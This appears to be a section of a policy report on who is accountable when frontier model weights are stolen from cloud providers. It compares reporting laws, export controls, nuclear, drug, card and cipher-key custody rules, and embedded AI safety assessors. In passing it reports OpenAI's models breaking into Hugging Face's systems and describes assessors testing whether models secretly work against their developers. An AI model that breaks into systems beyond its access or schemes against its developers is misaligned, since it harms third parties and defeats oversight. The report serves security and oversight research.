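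A different EU law, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, requires cloud companies to warn the national authority of a significant incident within 24 hours and give more detail within 72. They should also tell affected customers where appropriate. That notice is probably the most useful legal route by which a developer in Europe would learn of a break-in at its provider, though the provider initially decides whether an incident is significant.

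| Law | Who has the duty | Time to report | Does it cover the company hosting the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Only for models it develops itself |
| RAISE Act, New York | Developer | 72 hours | Only for models it develops itself |
| AI Act and code of practice, EU | Developer | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Only for models it develops itself |
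| NIS2, EU | Cloud and data-centre companies, among others | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Yes |

The developer's deadlines start only when the developer knows something. If a Californian developer's cloud company discovered a harmful theft, investigated it for 30 days and then told the developer, the state might not hear about it until

30 + 15 = 45 days

after the discovery. A contract can close most of this gap by requiring the provider to report a suspected theft within a day, before it has finished investigating. Whether the leading developers' contracts do so is secret.

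Under American trade secret law, a developer can sue a cloud company or employee that steals its weights, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. To win, the developer has to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret, so careful contracts and encryption help its legal case as well as its security. But the law doesn't require anyone to prevent theft. If a technician acted alone and against company rules, the developer might have a good claim only against the technician, who could never pay what a frontier model is worth.

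### Whether sending weights abroad needs a licence

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department created the first export control specifically for model weights, under the classification 4E091. It covered the non-public weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporting these weights to any country would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. Developers were due to start complying on 15 May 2025.

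Two days before that date, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. No replacement rule for weights appears to have followed. The remote-access rules of November 2026 cover the use of restricted chips from abroad, not the transfer of weights. In practice, a developer doesn't currently need a licence merely because it is sending a large model's weights to another country.

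Older export controls still generally apply to unpublished weights that leave the United States, even if the weights have no classification of their own. A developer would need a licence to send them to an embargoed country, to many of the companies on the government's restricted lists, or to a recipient it knew would use them for certain military or weapons purposes. Breaking these rules can lead to fines or prison.

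The developer normally has this duty too. In advisory opinions from 2009 and 2011, the Commerce Department said a cloud company doesn't become the exporter of data just because a customer stores or processes it on the company's machines. Under the regulations, sending or storing properly encrypted technology abroad doesn't count as an export if nobody else can decrypt it on the way and it isn't deliberately stored in Russia or certain other countries. That exemption suits a backup better than a working copy, because a machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

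Resale makes it harder to tell who the exporter is. If AWS chose to copy a developer's model to a new region to meet demand, AWS might be the exporter, or both companies might be. This no longer matters for most destinations, because neither company would need a licence. If the government controlled weights again, the developer and the cloud company would need to agree in advance who applies for the licence and who can stop a copy from crossing a border.

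## Ways of sharing accountability, compared with other industries

If someone steals weights from a provider's machines, the developer usually bears most of the loss, although the provider guards the building. There are four main ways to divide accountability, and companies can combine them:

| Arrangement | Incentive it creates | Typical failure | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer answers for everyone it hires | Choose contractors carefully and keep checking them | The developer can't see what a contractor does, or can't pay for the harm | EU lawmakers; suppliers, which avoid claims |
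| Duties split by layer | Each party does the work it is best placed to do | Nobody does a task that falls between two layers | Cloud companies |
| Joint liability, so that a victim can claim the whole loss from any party | Partners check on each other | The richest party pays, and everyone has a reason to hide mistakes | Mainly victims and their insurers |
| An independent body checks and certifies | Be ready to pass the check | The checker depends on the company for money or access, or the certificate goes out of date | Evaluators, some lawmakers, and leading developers if they can set limits |

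In September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. This general commitment doesn't settle who pays when a contractor makes the mistake.

Joint liability would matter most to outsiders. EU data protection law already imposes it. A company and the firm that processes personal data for it can each owe a victim full compensation, unless one proves it was in no way responsible. Whichever pays can then recover a share from the other. Under such a rule, the organisations affected by Irregular's faulty test environment could have claimed from Irregular or the developer without first proving who left the connection open. But joint liability might also delay warnings.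 Irregular warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and a firm liable for the full compensation might have spent longer consulting its lawyers first.

### Nuclear material

The rules for moving nuclear material are meant to ensure that somebody is always responsible for it. Under the standard safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), two states that ship material between them must agree on the point at which responsibility passes, which can be no later than arrival. A state that the shipment only passes through doesn't become responsible for it.

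American rules for companies are more detailed. For moderate quantities of enriched uranium or plutonium, a transfer works as follows:

1. The shipper tells the receiver which carrier is coming, how and when.
2. The receiver confirms that it will be ready. The shipment can't leave before then.
3. The shipper checks the locks and seals before departure, and the receiver checks them on arrival.
4. Both report the transfer to the government, the shipper by the end of the next working day and the receiver within ten days of receipt.

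A significant difference between the quantities reported sent and received requires an investigation. These rules would make most fictitious pickups of servers harder, because the receiver would know which truck to expect and would notice within hours if it didn't arrive. Police received no report of the Oakland theft for fifteen days.

Liability for a nuclear accident is similarly clear. Under the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator that sends the material remains liable until another operator accepts liability in writing or, if they have no such agreement, takes charge of the material. Victims normally claim from the operator even if a supplier caused the accident, and the operator must carry insurance. This is the closest model for a developer that is responsible for everyone it hires. Suppliers like this arrangement, and American reactor makers stayed out of the Indian market after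 a 2010 law there let operators recover money from suppliers.

It is hard to tell how much theft these rules prevent. More than half of the thefts of radioactive material reported to the IAEA's incident database since 1993 happened during authorised transport. Most of these involved industrial or medical sources, which are less heavily protected than weapons material. The figures show that transport remains a weak point even in a heavily regulated industry, but they don't compare losses before and after a rule changed.

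### Prescription medicines

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires each package of most prescription medicines to carry a code with the product number, a unique serial number, the lot and the expiry date. Each time the package changes owner, the seller sends the buyer an electronic record, and both must be authorised to trade. A company that finds a counterfeit or stolen package has 24 hours to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the trading partners that may have received it.

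Each company that owns a package of drugs keeps its own records for six years. There is no central database, so an investigator traces the package from one owner to the next. The same system would work for accelerators, which are fewer and far more valuable than packets of pills. But drug records track ownership, so ordinary carriers don't appear in them. Server records would also have to track custody, because many thefts happen while a carrier or warehouse has the goods.

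Electronic tracing of individual packages was due in November 2023, but the FDA gave most companies until 2025. That is too recent for a good evaluation, and no study appears to have measured whether counterfeiting fell. The older records were vulnerable to forgery. In 2022 the drug maker Gilead alleged that distributors had sold more than 85,000 counterfeit bottles of its HIV medicines over two years, with forged documents about their previous owners. A serial number makes forgery harder because the manufacturer can notice when the same number turns up twice. Serial numbers wouldn't have been enough in the Supermicro case, where the conspirators moved genuine labels to replicas. A record for accelerators should therefore use an identity that the chip can prove with its own cryptographic signature.

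### Payment cards

The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is the best existing model for splitting duties. A shop that hires a service provider to handle card data has to do four things:

- check the provider before hiring it
- obtain its written acknowledgement that it is responsible for the card data it handles
- record which requirements the shop meets, which the provider meets and which they share
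- check at least once a year that the provider still complies.

The provider must give its customers the information they need for this. A developer could copy these rules almost unchanged for a cloud company.

The evidence that the standard prevents theft is mixed. Verizon, which investigates breaches, reported in 2015 that of the companies whose breaches it had investigated over ten years, none was fully compliant when breached. The same report found that four out of five companies failed when assessors checked them between annual assessments. If compliance made no difference, about a fifth of the victims should have been compliant, so finding none is some evidence that it helps. The evidence is weak because investigators look harder for faults after a breach. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, about two months before thieves began copying its customers' card data.

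Better evidence supports changing who pays for losses. From October 2015, American card networks made whichever party had not adopted chip cards, the bank or the shop, pay for counterfeit-card fraud in shops. Visa reported that by March 2019 this fraud had fallen by 87% at shops that had adopted them. The chips stopped the counterfeits, but the liability rule gave shops a reason to buy the terminals. Total losses fell by less because some of the fraud moved online, where the chip offers no protection.

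### Government cipher keys

Cipher keys, the secret values that encrypt government messages, resemble model weights more than uranium or medicines do. In the US system, a named manager looks after each organisation's keys. For the most closely tracked keys, the sender lists every item by serial number on a standard form. The receiver inspects the package for tampering, checks the contents and signs a receipt, and the sender remains accountable until it comes back. A central office compares these forms with regular inventories. Two people must be present when anyone handles the most sensitive keys, and two people sign to confirm that they destroyed a key.

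This system failed badly in the case of John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began selling keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. Walker, who was at one point the official custodian of his ship's keys, photographed the key lists and put them back, so every inventory balanced. His spy ring lasted until 1985, and the FBI caught him only after his former wife reported him.

The Navy then tightened its two-person rules, and the government has since moved many keys to electronic devices that never display them. The second change is probably more useful for weights, because a technician can't photograph what no one can read. Confidential computing uses the same idea and has the same weakness if an attacker can open the machine.

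### Where the comparisons break down

| Item | Can someone copy it unseen? | What usually reveals the loss | How the owner can limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | No | A measurement or inventory | Recover it |
| Medicine | The label, but not the medicine | A repeated or unknown serial number | Recall the package |
| Card number | Yes | Purchases that the customer doesn't recognise | Cancel the card |
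| Cipher key | Yes | Often nothing | Replace the key, in many cases every day |
| Model weights | Yes | Often nothing | Little, once the copy has left |

Signatures and serial numbers work well for AI servers because thieves can't duplicate the hardware. For weights, a complete set of receipts shows who was supposed to have a copy, but not who made another. A bank can cancel a stolen card number, and a stolen cipher key reveals only the messages encrypted with it. Stolen weights keep working until newer models make them worthless, which could take a year or more.

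Records of weights are still worth keeping because they narrow the list of suspects and show whether each party did its job. But a developer should spend more on preventing readable copies than a drug company spends on preventing counterfeit labels, because the developer can't recall leaked weights.

### Independent checking of AI developers

The voluntary White House accord commits companies to having internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, oversight by a board committee, and an external auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose its own.

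Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside assessors work inside their offices. The main arrangements announced by late November 2026 were:

| Developer | Assessor | Subject | Important limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
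| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model behaviour and safeguards | Details not settled when announced |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Free discussion only with pre-approved staff |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | One selected run at first |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
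| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models in training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the strongest position at Anthropic. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

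OpenAI's terms are more restrictive, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not employee-like. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, takes no payment for the pilot and will give its unredacted findings to a board committee. This handles limited access well because readers can at least see the limits.

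Independence also depends on who pays. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this view. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the funding contributed.

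The checkers may also lack time. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, two METR staff and another researcher had six days on site to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

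Every assessor is also another contractor with access. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, and it called both incidents near-misses. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Withholding it reduces the damage from a leak but makes it harder to check how well the company protects its most sensitive information.

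### Whether the assessors check suppliers

None of the announced tasks covers a cloud provider, a carrier or a data-labelling firm. The OpenAI assessments concern models, training and safeguards. The blogger at thezvi objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four even checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can verify whether a company is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic has committed to protecting its weights, so METR could presumably ask what evidence it has about its partners' security. But METR would be relying on Anthropic's files about Amazon or Google, and no announced term lets it inspect their data centres or interview their technicians.

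Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Under the Bank Service Company Act, American regulators can examine an outside firm's work for a bank as if the bank did the work itself. AI assessors lack this power, and a developer can give it to them only by negotiating inspection rights with each supplier.

California may eventually create a way for audits of AI companies to cover their suppliers. Two laws signed in September 2026 set rules for auditors who check whether an AI company's internal controls comply with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors can't review their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their objectivity, and they must keep reports for ten years. The laws don't require audits,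 although an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability. If a developer's published framework relied on a cloud company's guards and logs, a thorough auditor would need to see evidence from that company but would have no right to demand it.

OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. It argued that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). A cloud company with many customers has a similar interest in one recognised audit, because otherwise every developer would inspect it separately.

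### A responsibility matrix for one rack and one model

Suppose a developer is about to use a new compute provider. The provider buys a GB200 rack from a server builder, on terms that pass the risk of loss to the provider at pickup, and the developer then sends the provider a model. In the matrix below, E marks existing practice (at least some companies already do it, or current rules already have this effect) and P marks a proposal.

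| Step | Who acts | Who verifies | Record that proves it | Who pays if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup | Builder's warehouse releases the rack to the carrier (E) | Provider confirms the driver and truck before release (P) | Bill of lading (E); provider's release code (P) | Provider or its insurer (E); broker, if it skipped an agreed identity check (P) |
| Receipt | Provider's dock staff (E) | Builder compares the reported serial numbers with its own list (P) | Signed delivery receipt (E); matching reports from both sides (P) | Carrier up to its limit, then provider or its insurer (E) |
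| First power-on | Provider, on an isolated network (P) | Developer checks the signed measurements (P) | Measurements from the builder's last test and the provider's first start (P) | Builder for a change before pickup, provider for one after it (P) |
| Weight transfer | Developer (E) | A second approver at the developer (E); a key service that checks the machines (E) | Approval log (E); provider's signed receipt for the copy (P) | Developer (E); provider up to an agreed sum, if it broke a named duty (P) |
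| Daily operation | Provider for building and firmware, developer for its software and accounts (E) | Independent auditor with access to both companies (P) | Each company's own logs (E); one combined record of repairs, log-ins and copies (P) | Developer for most of the loss (E); provider up to a higher limit (P) |
| Incident notice | Provider warns the developer within 24 hours (P); developer reports to the state where the law requires it (E) | Auditor checks that the provider searched all affected machines (P) | Dated notice and list of machines (P) | Developer for fines over its own late reports (E); provider for harm caused by its delay (P) |
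| Contract exit | Provider erases or destroys drives (E); developer closes accounts and destroys keys (P) | Developer compares the erasure reports with its list of copies (P) | Erasure reports (E); a closed entry for every copy (P) | Developer (E); provider for any copy it failed to declare (P) |

Leading developers keep their contracts secret, so some of the proposals may already be in use. In the matrix, the receiver's confirmation comes from nuclear transport, the written division of duties from the payment card industry, and the signed receipt from the handling of cipher keys.

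Every entry for verification names a party. Hurel and colleagues assign some controls to both parties, but for a daily task it is safer to name one party to do the work and another to check it.

Together, the two sets of measurements help show when a rack was changed. A failed check at first power-on tells the provider only that something has changed. If the builder's records show that the same component passed on the day of pickup, the change probably happened in transit. The developer then withholds the key, so no weights are at risk, and the provider claims on its insurance or against the carrier. If the builder has no earlier record, it should have to show that the rack was sound when it left.

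As with Irregular's tests, a provider may discover in June that a server has had a flaw since January, so the incident row has to cover both past and current work.

The payment column has the most effect on what a provider does. Suppose that separating physical access from software control would cost the provider $1 million a year and cut the annual chance of a theft from 2% to 1%. If the provider's liability is limited to $50 million, the precaution saves it

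1% × $50 million = $500,000 a year,

so it has no financial reason to act. With a limit of $200 million the saving is $2 million, and the precaution is worth buying. The limit has to exceed $100 million before the provider gains anything. The probabilities are invented, but the problem is real wherever a contract limits the provider's liability to a year's fees.

A provider would charge more for a higher limit, and a small provider might not find an insurer willing to cover it. The developer could then accept the lower limit and pay for the precaution itself, if the contract lets an auditor confirm that the provider carried it out.
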